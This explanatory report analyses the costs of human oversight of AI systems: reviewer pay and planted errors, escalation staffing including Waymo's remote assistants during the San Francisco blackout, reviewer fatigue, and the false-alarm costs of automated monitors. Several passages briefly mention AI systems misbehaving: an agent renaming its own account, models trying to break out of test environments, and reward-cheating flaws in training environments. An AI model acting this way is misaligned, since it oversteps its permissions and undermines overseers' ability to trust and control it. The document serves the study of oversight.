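Here e is the dollar value the reviewer puts on the effort or boredom of careful checking, not the price the firm pays for a review. Suppose e is $1 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the bonus has to be at least $25. If the AI improves and is wrong only 0.1% of the time, the bonus has to be at least $1,250. The firm pays the bonus on nearly every case, mostly because the AI was right. At the 0.1% error rate, it would spend about $12.5 million over 10,000 cases to catch eight errors.

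Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a partly AI-written summary of their research by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, firms may respond by putting off adopting better AI, letting the AI work alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people alert.

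The summary also recommends AI whose weaknesses are predictable. This helps because the formula depends on the error rate among the cases people review. In the earlier example, the error rate was 12% in the riskiest tenth of cases, so a bonus of about $10 would be enough for those cases.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment needed to keep a reviewer working grows at least as fast as 1/p, where p is the error rate. Under any other payment rule based only on correct outputs, the necessary payment still grows without limit as p falls, but the minimum they prove grows much more slowly. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, that minimum rises by a factor of about 2.3 when the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, compared with 50 under proportional pay.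 The payment actually needed may be higher.

The paradox also depends on Yin and colleagues' assumption that a payment can't be negative, which rules out fines. If the firm could fine the reviewer $1,250 for each error she let through, she would have the same reason to check, and the fines would average only $0.25 a case. But few employees would accept such a contract, and many couldn't pay the fine.

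The firm could also pay $1,250 for each real error that a reviewer corrects, which would cost an average of only $1 a case. The proof doesn't rule this out, because the payment depends on whether the AI was wrong as well as on whether the final output is right. But the reviewer would earn the bonus only once in 1,250 cases on average, which would make it an unreliable source of income. The firm would also have to confirm each correction.

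People also check for reasons other than bonuses. The coding participants were paid for their time, and nearly all did more than the required check. The paradox is most worrying where the work is dull, errors are rare and nobody would notice a skipped check.

### Planting known errors

Yin and colleagues propose making errors more common on purpose. For a small share of cases, ρ, the firm already knows the correct answer and shows the reviewer a wrong one. It pays her a bonus, b, if she corrects it. She can't tell which cases these are, so checking is worth her effort if

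ρ × q × b ≥ e

The bonus needed no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. If 5% of cases contain planted errors, a bonus of $25 for each one found is enough whether the AI is wrong 5% of the time or 0.1%. In 10,000 cases, the reviewer would find 400 of the 500 planted errors and earn $10,000, or $1 for each case she checked.

The firm would also spend $3,000 on reviews of the 500 planted cases, at $6 each, though it already knows about their errors. Somebody has to prepare those cases, and the firm must stop the 100 planted errors that the reviewer misses from taking effect. If the firm planted errors in only 1% of cases and paid $125 for each one found, the bonuses would still total $10,000, but reviewing the planted cases would cost only $600.

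Kovrr recommended planting errors to measure how well people review, and planting fewer makes that measurement less precise. If reviewers find 400 of 500 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is 76% to 83%, compared with 67% to 89% if they find 40 of 50.

These figures apply to real errors only if the planted ones are equally hard to find. A firm that planted errors like the ignored refunds could measure a detection rate of 75% while its reviewers missed nearly all of the hardest kind. Yin and colleagues suggest planting errors by either altering the AI's answers or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. Altered answers are easy to produce in quantity, but may not look like the AI's usual mistakes. Past mistakes are realistic, but the firm needs enough of them, and an updated model may make different ones. If reviewers learn to recognise planted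 errors, they can collect the bonuses without checking anything else.

The proof assumes that reviewers know the terms and respond rationally to them. Real reviewers might also resent what looks like a trap. In the coding experiment, the share of silent errors people fixed rose from 28% to 51% after they had seen how their first three solutions did. That is slightly encouraging, though practice may explain some of the rise. People also seemed to become less vigilant after one correct task, which suggests that occasional planted errors wouldn't keep everyone alert.

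### When the worker decides how much to check

A reviewer in the contracting paradox chooses only whether to check. Many workers also choose whether to use AI in the first place. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi model both choices in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*. A worker gives a share d of her tasks to AI and puts effort s into checking each one. If she does a task herself, she gets it right with probability h. The AI gets it right with probability a, and she catches a share q(s) of its errors and redoes those tasks. Her overall success rate is

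(1 − d)h + d[a + (1 − a) × q(s) × h]

She weighs this against the effort of doing, checking and redoing tasks. For any given level of checking, each extra task she gives to AI changes her payoff by the same amount, so she does best to give it every task if that amount is positive and none if it is negative. A slight change in her ability can turn a small negative amount into a small positive one, which switches her best choice from giving the AI nothing to giving it everything.

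The table applies the paper's example values to four workers. The AI gets 65% of tasks right, and a worker alone gets 75% right. Getting a task right instead of wrong is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer, who bears only 30% of the burden of the worker's effort. Doing a task takes a fast worker 1 point of effort and a slow worker 2.

| Worker | AI errors she could catch at full effort | What she does | Tasks right | Her payoff, before and with AI | Employer's payoff, before and with AI |
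|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | Every task herself | 75% | 3.5, 3.5 | 7.2, 7.2 |
| Fast | 42% | Gives AI everything, catches 35% of errors | 74% | 3.5, 3.5 | 7.2, 7.0 |
| Slow | 17% | Gives AI everything, checks nothing | 65% | 2.5, 3.1 | 6.9, 4.9 |
| Slow | 80% | Gives AI everything, catches 71% of errors | 84% | 2.5, 4.6 | 6.9, 9.4 |

The two fast workers are almost equally good at checking, yet one never uses AI and the other always does. The second gains too little from the switch to show in the table, and her employer loses. If she checked with full effort, the employer's payoff would be 7.4, higher than before AI. But she would make all the extra effort herself and receive only part of the benefit, so she checks less.

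The slow worker who checks badly does more damage. She saves the effort of doing the tasks, but her employer gets work that is right 65% of the time instead of 75%, even though she isn't biased or misinformed. An employer that measured only her speed would count this as a success. The slow worker who checks well becomes much more valuable, because her employer now depends more on her judgement than on her speed.

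Better AI can make the problem worse. A fast worker who could catch only 17% of errors does every task herself when the AI's accuracy is 65%. If its accuracy rises to 70%, she hands it every task without checking the results. Her success rate then falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2. Raising the AI's accuracy above 75% would reverse these losses.

The model leaves out most of what complicates offices, such as colleagues who notice poor work. In its basic form, every task is equally difficult. Real workers also mix AI and manual work, partly because some tasks suit AI better than others. The jumps would probably look smoother in a real firm, but the worker's interests would still differ from the employer's.

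An employer could respond by rewarding careful work more, but *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) shows why it may decide not to. In their model, careful work always succeeds, quick work succeeds only some of the time, and the employer sees only the result. AI makes both kinds of work easier but helps more with quick work. Careful work then takes more effort relative to quick work, so the employer has to pay more to get it.

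Suppose careful work costs a worker $10 in effort and always succeeds, while quick work costs $6 and succeeds 80% of the time. Each success is worth $100 to the firm. To make careful work worthwhile for the worker, the firm must pay $20 per success, which leaves it $80. It would earn $74 from quick work, so it pays for careful work. With AI, the effort costs fall to $9 and $2. The firm would now have to pay $35 per success for careful work and would earn $65. It can earn $78 from quick work by paying just enough to cover the worker's effort, so it stops paying for careful work. The worker loses the $10 she used to gain from the job, and the firm earns $2 less than it did before AI. Even though the firm is worse off, it could end up in this position if workers start using AI on their own.

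Fahn and colleagues base their assumption on studies in which AI was most helpful to people in reaching an acceptable standard. The effect could be reversed where AI makes careful checking much quicker, as the assistant for court clerks did.

### Can people judge work they no longer do?

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out an irony of automation. When a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and so is less able to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect on the people who oversee them. They cite studies linking long use of automated systems to weaker critical thinking and less ability to notice when something is wrong. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but that doesn't show that they would miss an error.

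In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents reported by *Hedwig* (2026), 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code, and 13 about subtle bugs that pass review. The coding experiment suggests that any loss of programming skill from delegation would matter, because people who knew more Python fixed more silent errors.

In the same experiment, however, people who often gave AI long tasks were no worse at fixing silent errors than people who seldom did. The group was small and people rated their own experience, so this result can't rule out a gradual loss of skill. Participants also got better at targeting their checks within a single session, which suggests that people can learn to review without doing all the work themselves. Finding the missing refunds depended more on understanding how refunds work than on being able to write the code.

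How well a reviewer catches errors may depend on whether they learned the work before AI took it over. A developer with ten years' experience can lose some fluency and still recognise a bad design, but a newcomer who has only ever approved an agent's code may never learn to recognise one. Catalini and colleagues expected a shortage of experts for this reason. In Fahn and colleagues' model, firms also stop offering some of the jobs in which people are paid to exercise judgement.

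Employers can have reviewers keep doing some cases without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training, rotating people between roles and other routines that preserve skill. Suppose a reviewer who works 160 hours a month spends 16 of them on cases without AI, and AI would have halved the time those cases took. The firm loses eight hours, or 5% of her time. That is a small loss if it prevents a serious fall in the number of errors she catches, but none of these experiments followed reviewers long enough to show how quickly their skills fade.

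## Escalation: passing cases to people, and the staff it takes

Escalated cases arrive whenever the AI system runs into difficulty, and the work usually stops until somebody answers. The people who handle them therefore can't work at their own pace, as reviewers of finished outputs can. An employer has to pay for them to be available as well as for the time they spend deciding.

### One escalation from start to finish

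Some of the most detailed public descriptions of escalation come from companies that run self-driving vehicles. In February 2026, US Senator Markey's office sent seven of them 14 questions about their remote assistants, the people who advise a vehicle when its software can't interpret a situation. Those that replied include Aurora (2026), which makes self-driving trucks, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. An AI agent that handles refunds for a shop would escalate cases in much the same way.

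An escalation starts with a trigger, such as a refund above a limit, a risk score above the firm's threshold, an alert from a monitor or a request from the agent. Every trigger, including false alarms, takes up a reviewer's time.

The software then holds the action at an "approval checkpoint" (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*). The customer waits, and any later step that depends on the refund is delayed too. According to Waymo's letter, its cars instead keep driving while they wait for advice, and the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers. This avoids most of the delay, but Waymo still needs people on duty for the other requests.

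Next, the reviewer needs to know what the case is about, what the agent has already done, why it stopped and what it proposes to do. If the handover leaves any of this out, she has to reconstruct it from the log. The agent that renamed its own account took 98 actions, and reading them all at five seconds each would take about eight minutes. At Motional, another self-driving company, the vehicle sends the assistant a description of the situation and a proposed plan, which the assistant can approve or replace.

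The case then waits in a queue until someone is free, and that person may also need the right qualifications. Waymo, for example, sends each request only to an assistant certified for that type. Organisations either let cases wait or keep spare staff on hand, and both cost money.

The decision on an escalated case can be quick, but it may depend on who makes it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had an AI model play three kinds of reviewer and label 125 actions proposed by a coding agent. The "pragmatic" reviewer labelled 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one 45. Human reviewers might differ less, but a firm that doesn't tell its reviewers how much risk to accept will get inconsistent decisions.

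The situation may have changed by the time an answer arrives, so the system has to check it again before resuming. Waymo describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. A refund agent should likewise check that nobody has paid the customer in the meantime. The reviewer may also need a moment to return to her earlier work.

Finally, somebody has to record the decision and the reason for it. Aurora starts recording as soon as an assistant opens the software. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, creates a ticket for later review. Records take time to make and read, but they can reduce future escalations. Motional, for example, uses plans that people have reviewed to train its driving software.

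Suppose a refund reviewer spends two minutes working out what happened, one minute deciding and one minute recording the reason. At $36 an hour, those four minutes cost $2.40, of which only 60 cents pays for the decision.

### Why two people's work needs three people

Suppose the refund system handles 1,000 cases an hour and escalates 3% of them, and each escalated case takes a person four minutes. Those 30 cases add up to 120 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep two people fully busy.

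The firm needs at least three people because cases arrive irregularly. Time that reviewers spend idle when no cases are waiting can't be used later, when five arrive together. Two reviewers would have no spare capacity to clear the backlog from busy spells, so the queue would tend to keep growing.

Call centres estimate waiting times with a formula called Erlang C, named after the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang. It assumes that cases arrive at random, that handling times vary randomly around their average, and that every case waits until someone handles it. The average wait is then

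chance that everyone is busy × handling time / (people on duty − people the work would keep fully busy)

With three people and a 3% escalation rate, everyone is busy when 44% of new cases arrive, so the average wait is 0.44 × 4/(3 − 2), or about 1.8 minutes. At 4%, the work would keep 2.67 people fully busy. Everyone is then busy when 80% of new cases arrive, so the average wait rises to 0.80 × 4/0.33, or about 9.6 minutes.

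| Escalation rate | Cases per hour | Share of time three people are busy | Average wait with three people | Average wait with four people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 67% | 1.8 minutes | 0.3 minutes |
| 3.5% | 35 | 78% | 3.7 minutes | 0.6 minutes |
| 4% | 40 | 89% | 9.6 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| 4.4% | 44 | 98% | 57 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| 5% | 50 | Always | Keeps growing | 3.9 minutes |

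Ten more cases an hour make the average wait more than five times as long, because they use up two-thirds of the spare capacity. Having reviewers idle for a third of the day keeps the wait under two minutes, though a manager may see it as a sign that the team is too big. This idle time adds $1.20 to the cost of each case at the 3% rate, bringing it to $3.60.

Larger teams need proportionally less spare capacity, because busy and quiet spells partly cancel out. With ten times as many cases at the 3% rate, the work would keep 20 people fully busy, and 22 people would keep the average wait to about 1.1 minutes. Ten separate teams of three would use 30 people and still have longer waits. A firm loses some of this advantage if only a few of its reviewers can handle each type of case.

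Keeping three people on duty around the clock takes 12 employees if they work the same hours as Aurora's assistants. Those assistants work 12-hour shifts, three one week and four the next, or 42 hours a week on average, so it takes four of them to fill one post for all 168 hours of the week. May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus half an hour for lunch, a total of 80 minutes in a day of eight and a quarter hours. With similar breaks, the three posts would need about 14 employees, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

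### Waymo's 70 assistants and the San Francisco blackout

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for about every 43 vehicles. The actual ratio, which Waymo withheld from a senator as confidential, may differ because at any time some vehicles are parked or charging, and some assistants handle only certain requests.

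Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, according to the same statement. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so each ride uses on average at most about 1.8 minutes of assistants' paid time, including the time they spend waiting for requests. A driver would spend far more paid time on each ride. Waymo also told the senator that requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved, but gave no numbers.

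An average like this can hide a serious shortage, because Erlang C's assumption of random arrivals fails when one event affects many vehicles at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the surge in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

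SFCTA, the county transportation authority, gives a harsher account. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Waymo apologised at a hearing in March 2026 but would not disclose its staffing ratio or say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

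If 1,500 cars each sent one request at once, 70 assistants would have about 21 requests each. At 30 seconds a request, clearing them would take 11 minutes, and many of the cars would soon reach another dark signal. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, since a company that runs thousands of identical systems should expect them to need help at the same time. The same could happen to the refund agent if a supplier recalled a popular product.

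### When there is more work than people can check

In a queue, the shortage of reviewers shows up as delay. If an organisation doesn't hold the work until someone is free, some of it goes unchecked. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives a formula for the share that gets checked:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × V/(κ × G), up to a maximum of 100%

The share of checking that gets done depends on how much of it software can do, how much time people have, how long each case takes them, and how many cases there are. Suppose software can do 20% of the checking and there are enough people for half of the rest. The checked share is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. If the AI system doubles its output and the firm hires nobody, people can cover only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 40%.

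Gan points out that the formula doesn't describe how many errors get through. The formula also treats the time per case as fixed, whereas reviewers under pressure can spend less time on each one. Gan's data on ICLR, the machine-learning conference, suggest that this may happen. Each submitted paper has received about four reviews since 2021, so the number of reviews has kept up with submissions. But since 2022, reviews have become shorter and reviewers less confident in them.

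In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

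| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with automated review | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests with human review stayed at 68% because reviewers took on more. If each reviewer had kept to their old number of reviews, the share would have fallen to about 43%. Most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled, while their reviews with comments stayed at about three a month. This suggests that reviewers had little extra time for reviews that produce comments, but it doesn't prove that they stopped checking, since a silent approval can follow a careful reading.

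The company saw no obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects. The company may previously have reviewed more than it needed to, or the problems caused by reviewing less may take longer to appear. The study covers one company that gave its staff unlimited AI tools, and the review figures only describe what happened there.

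Human capacity can also limit how much work gets finished. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who took up AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised commits (saved sets of code changes) by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and software releases by only 30%.

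Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing and planning a release. The two are poor substitutes, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25 (zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all). If code and human effort start out equally important to a stage and human effort stays fixed, then by the model's formula, doubling the amount of code raises that stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26%.

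This supports the idea that people become the limit as AI output grows, but it doesn't show that review is the main obstacle, since people also have to decide what to build and when to release it. Demand may be another limit, because the study found more new apps in major app stores but no increase in total use. The data leave out most software that companies write for themselves.

### Fatigue and the best escalation rate

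If careful attention is limited, escalating more cases could make a system less safe. Turan tested this idea with a simulated reviewer who becomes less reliable as cases pile up. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C), but never more than 100% or less than 20%

A reviewer's capacity, C, is the number of cases they can handle before getting tired. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th case, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

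Suppose ten of 100 actions are dangerous, and the AI system's risk scores put all ten among the riskiest 40. A reviewer who sees only those 40, in random order, catches 9.4 of the dangerous actions on average, but she catches only 5.6 if she sees all 100. Reviewing the 60 harmless actions leaves her too tired to notice many of the dangerous ones.

Turan ran the simulation on the 125 coding actions, which an AI model had scored for risk. He had labelled 83 of them dangerous enough to need approval or blocking.

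| Cases before the reviewer tires | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions missed at that rate | Dangerous actions missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A system that escalates too few cases lets dangerous actions through, but one that escalates too many tires the reviewer, who then lets them through instead. Turan first found that the best policy was to escalate almost everything, because he counted letting through the worst actions as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. That conclusion changed when he added reviewer fatigue to his model.

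The result follows largely from the assumptions. Turan did not measure any human reviewers, and he chose the shape of the fatigue curve himself. In his formula, reviewers don't recover after a break, and a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which was not true of the people in the web and coding experiments. He also chose mostly hard cases, so an escalation rate of 64% would be far too high for most businesses.

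The result also depends on how well the system ranks risk. If the ten dangerous actions in the example were spread evenly across all 100, escalating 40 would catch 3.8 of them and escalating all 100 would catch 5.6. Even a tired reviewer catches some errors, so escalating everything is better when the risk scores are useless. A firm should test its scores before using fatigue as a reason to escalate less.

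Turan proposes a study with real reviewers as the next step. A firm could get a rough answer sooner by planting known errors early and late in a shift and comparing how many its reviewers catch. If they catch far fewer late in the shift, the firm could shorten shifts or escalate fewer cases. May Mobility's frequent breaks might also help, though the company gives no data on whether they do.

### Five ways to relieve an overloaded team

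The refund team with three people and a 4% escalation rate shows how the main remedies compare. The waits come from the same formula as before.

| Change | Average wait | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 minutes | Delay |
| Add a fourth person | 1.1 minutes | $36 an hour |
| Escalate 30 cases an hour, not 40 | 1.8 minutes | Errors in the ten cases nobody checks |
| Improve the handover, so that a case takes three minutes | 1.3 minutes | Development work |
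| Answer ten similar cases an hour with one decision | About 2.0 minutes | A wrong decision affects all ten |

Adding staff is the simplest remedy when the overload is permanent, but it takes time. Motional's training lasts about 60 days, so hiring can't relieve a sudden surge. Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, monitors how busy its assistants are. When they are overloaded, it can bring in more of them, move requests to another centre or put fewer taxis on the road. A refund system could likewise take on fewer new cases until the queue is shorter. That gives up some of the time the AI saves, but only during the surge.

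Removing triggers is cheaper than hiring if very few of the cases no longer escalated are wrong. With a 70% detection rate and a $200 loss per error, leaving ten cases unchecked costs less than the fourth person's $36 if fewer than about 2.6% of such cases are wrong. Waymo took this approach after the blackout. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small, and it is now giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Better software can remove the need for some triggers. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of Motional's remote requests in 2022 and now account for about 6%, although Motional doesn't say how much the total has fallen.

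A better handover saves time on every escalated case. In the example, cutting one minute from the handling time reduces the wait more than cutting a quarter of the escalations, and every escalated case still gets a human decision. But the faster decisions may be worse, because approving a ready-made plan takes less effort than working out what to do, and people in the web experiments easily accepted an agent's steps when they looked sensible. A firm that shortens the handover should check that reviewers still catch as many errors.

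Batching works when many cases raise the same question. If an unclear clause in the refund policy triggers ten escalations an hour, a reviewer can decide once how to read it. Some cases also have to be solved together. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of internet law, describes how some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking one another. Clearing the jam might require moving particular cars first, which is hard if staff handle each request separately. Holding cases back to form a batch adds delay, so batching suits refund requests better than traffic problems.

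The firm also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. In the overloaded refund team, 53% of cases would wait more than five minutes, compared with 13% at the 3% escalation rate. A safe default limits the harm from the delay. If an Aurora truck gets no reply, it is supposed to make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. The refund agent could hold the refund and tell the customer to expect an answer the next day.

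But stopping isn't always safe. Hundreds of stationary cars can block an ambulance, even if one may only be a nuisance. Organisations have to test what happens when every copy of the system uses the default at once, and how long people can tolerate it. A shop can leave refunds unpaid overnight, but a hospital can't leave an urgent referral unsent until someone has time to read it. The hospital should pass an unanswered request to a second person on call, and it has to pay for that person even on nights when they aren't needed.

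## Automated monitoring and the human work it creates

An automated monitor can check each case for perhaps a cent, but a person then reviews every case it flags, at hundreds of times the cost. When errors are rare, most flagged cases turn out to be fine, and reviewing these false alarms can cost far more than running the monitor.

### What monitoring money buys

Monitoring an AI agent requires a record of its instructions, its actions and their results, and often the reasoning it wrote along the way. Suppose 100,000 cases a month each leave a megabyte of text, and storing and searching a gigabyte costs $2. The bill is $200. If the agent also saves ten megabytes of screenshots per case, the bill rises to $2,200. TechRadar's *Could AI agents be causing surprise bills at your business?* reports a survey in which 57% of organisations worried that their monitoring data cost more than the systems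 being monitored. The survey recorded concerns rather than measured costs, and Splunk, which ran it, sells software for handling such data.

Fixed rules, such as an alert whenever an agent tries to change a user account, are the cheapest checks and cost almost nothing to run. Unlike these rules, an AI model can read a whole case and judge whether something looks wrong, either by grading the finished output or by watching the agent's actions as they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, so a false alarm stops good work.

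Someone also has to decide who receives which alert and update the rules and thresholds when the AI system changes. If a developer spends two days a month on this at $90 an hour, the work costs $1,440 a month.

Firms can save money by running a cheap check on everything and an expensive one only on cases that look doubtful. OpenAI does this with its own models, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Simple probes detect patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models check its reasoning and actions, and investigating agents examine the full record to determine whether a person needs to step in.

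Suppose a check costing a tenth of a cent per case covers all 100,000 cases and passes 10% of them to a check costing ten cents per case. The total is $1,100, compared with $10,000 for running the expensive check on everything. If the cheap check passes on 90% of the errors and the expensive one flags 94% of those, together they flag about 85% of all errors, because the expensive check never runs on the errors that the cheap one let through.

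Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, study two-stage checking for customers who pay an AI provider by results and can't see whether it has used a cheaper model. They warn that the cost of more elaborate checks often outweighs the benefit of more accurate results. In one example, good work is worth 2 to the customer and costs the provider 1, but the customer can recognise it only by paying 1 for an inspection, which uses up the entire gain from the deal.

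### Seven false alarms for every real error

Let v be what the monitor costs per case, h the share of wrong outputs it flags, and g the share of good outputs it flags by mistake. As before, p is the error rate and c is the cost of a human review. The cost per case is

v + [p × h + (1 − p) × g] × c

Suppose a firm has 100,000 cases, of which 0.5% are wrong. A monitor costs one cent per case and flags 85% of the errors and 3% of the good cases. Having a person review a flagged case costs $6. The monitor flags 425 of the 500 errors and 2,985 of the 99,500 good cases, so about one in eight of the 3,410 flagged cases is a real error. The monitor costs $1,000 and the reviews cost about $20,500. The firm therefore spends about 21 cents per case, nearly all of it on human review.

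Reviewing everything would cost $600,000, about 28 times as much as reviewing with the monitor. If reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the cases they see, they would catch 350 errors with full review and about 298 with the monitor. Each additional error caught by full review would cost about $11,000.

If each error costs $200, the firm comes out about $38,000 ahead with the monitor. The false-alarm rate could rise from 3% to about 9.4% before monitoring cost more than it saved. Halving the 3% rate would save about $9,000, while getting the monitor for free would save only $1,000. The firm could therefore pay nearly ten cents per check for a monitor that raised half as many false alarms.

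A better AI system does little to reduce the follow-up work, because most of that work comes from good cases.

| Error rate | Cases flagged | Share of flags that are real errors | Human follow-up | Net gain or loss from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7,100 | 60% | $42,600 | +$551,400 |
| 0.5% | 3,410 | 12% | $20,460 | +$38,040 |
| 0.05% | 3,041 | 1.4% | $18,246 | −$13,296 |

When the error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, the firm has 90% fewer errors but only 11% fewer flags. A monitor that was worth its cost can therefore start to lose money as the AI system improves. The firm then has to raise the alarm threshold, or keep the monitor only where an error would cost much more than $200.

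In the main example, the monitor misses 75 errors, which costs $15,000. But reviewers who catch only 70% of errors would also approve about 128 wrong outputs that the monitor had flagged. Reviewers who have just opened seven harmless cases may well assume the eighth is harmless too.

Anthropic used automated checks to look for flaws in its training environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards for success. These flaws included ways to earn the reward by cheating. A person had to decide what to do about each flagged environment, and by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. It also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

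The errors that a monitor misses are expensive to find. In the example, the monitor leaves 96,590 cases unflagged, and 75 of them are wrong. Even perfect reviewers would have to open about 12,900 randomly chosen cases to find ten of those errors, at a cost of about $77,000.

### How well AI graders agree with experts

Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automated grader for GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks. It is faster and cheaper than the experts. The grader chose between a model's work and a person's, or called a tie. The researchers scored its agreement with the experts as 1 when their choices matched, 0 when they were opposite, and one half when only one of them called a tie. By this measure, agreement averaged 65.7% between the grader and experts, and 70.8% among the experts themselves.

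The five-point gap doesn't show that the grader is almost as good as an expert, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would have scored at least 50%. Experts also disagreed with each other so often that agreement with one of them is weak evidence of being right. The researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, some because they needed internet access or a programming language that the grader couldn't run. They don't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

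Agreement is an even worse guide to a monitor's value when errors are rare. The monitor in the example is right in 96.9% of cases, but a useless monitor that never flagged anything would be right in 99.5%. A firm needs to know separately what share of errors and what share of good cases the monitor flags.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) report newer results in this form in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. They tested AI checkers on mathematical proofs, where a system may produce many wrong attempts for each valid one. People read only the proofs that the checker passes, so a wrongly rejected proof may be a lost discovery. They therefore capped the share of valid proofs that a checker could reject, and measured how many invalid ones it removed within that limit.

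OSVerify checks proofs in two stages. The first divides a proof into parts and searches each part for possible errors. The second takes one alleged error at a time and judges whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The rationale is that checking a specific alleged error is easier than finding one. The table shows the share of invalid proofs removed when a checker could reject at most 5% of the valid ones. All four methods used gpt-oss-120b, an older OpenAI model.

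| Method | Putnam100 (student competition) | Hard2Verify (competition) | FirstProof-Eval (research) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement of the whole proof | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote of 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The zeros occur because a single judgement rejected too many valid proofs to stay within the limit. If one proof in 20 is valid, an expert without a checker reads 20 proofs for each valid one. At the Putnam100 rates, that falls to about 13 with voting, 7 with OSVerify and 3 with the trained version.

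Nie and colleagues used weak models to imitate problems too hard for the checker to solve. They also set each checker's threshold using the same proofs on which they tested it, which inflates the results. When they set the threshold using separate Putnam proofs, OSVerify still rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs, while wrongly rejecting 2 of 50 valid ones. Whether the method works as well on contracts or refunds is unknown.

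### What more checking costs in computation

AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. On Hard2Verify, OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per proof, roughly half of them to judge alleged errors. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents per million tokens, a check would cost about nine cents, which is trivial if it saves a mathematician an hour. For the firm with 100,000 cases, such checks would add about $8,400 to the monitoring bill, nearly as much as they would save by halving the false alarms.

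How a checker uses computation matters more than how much it uses. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam proof and the same 5% limit, voting removed 41% of invalid proofs, OSVerify 86% and the trained version 95%. Asking the same model for 64 judgements of each proof instead of 16 did not raise the share removed, which went from 41.4% to 39.7%.

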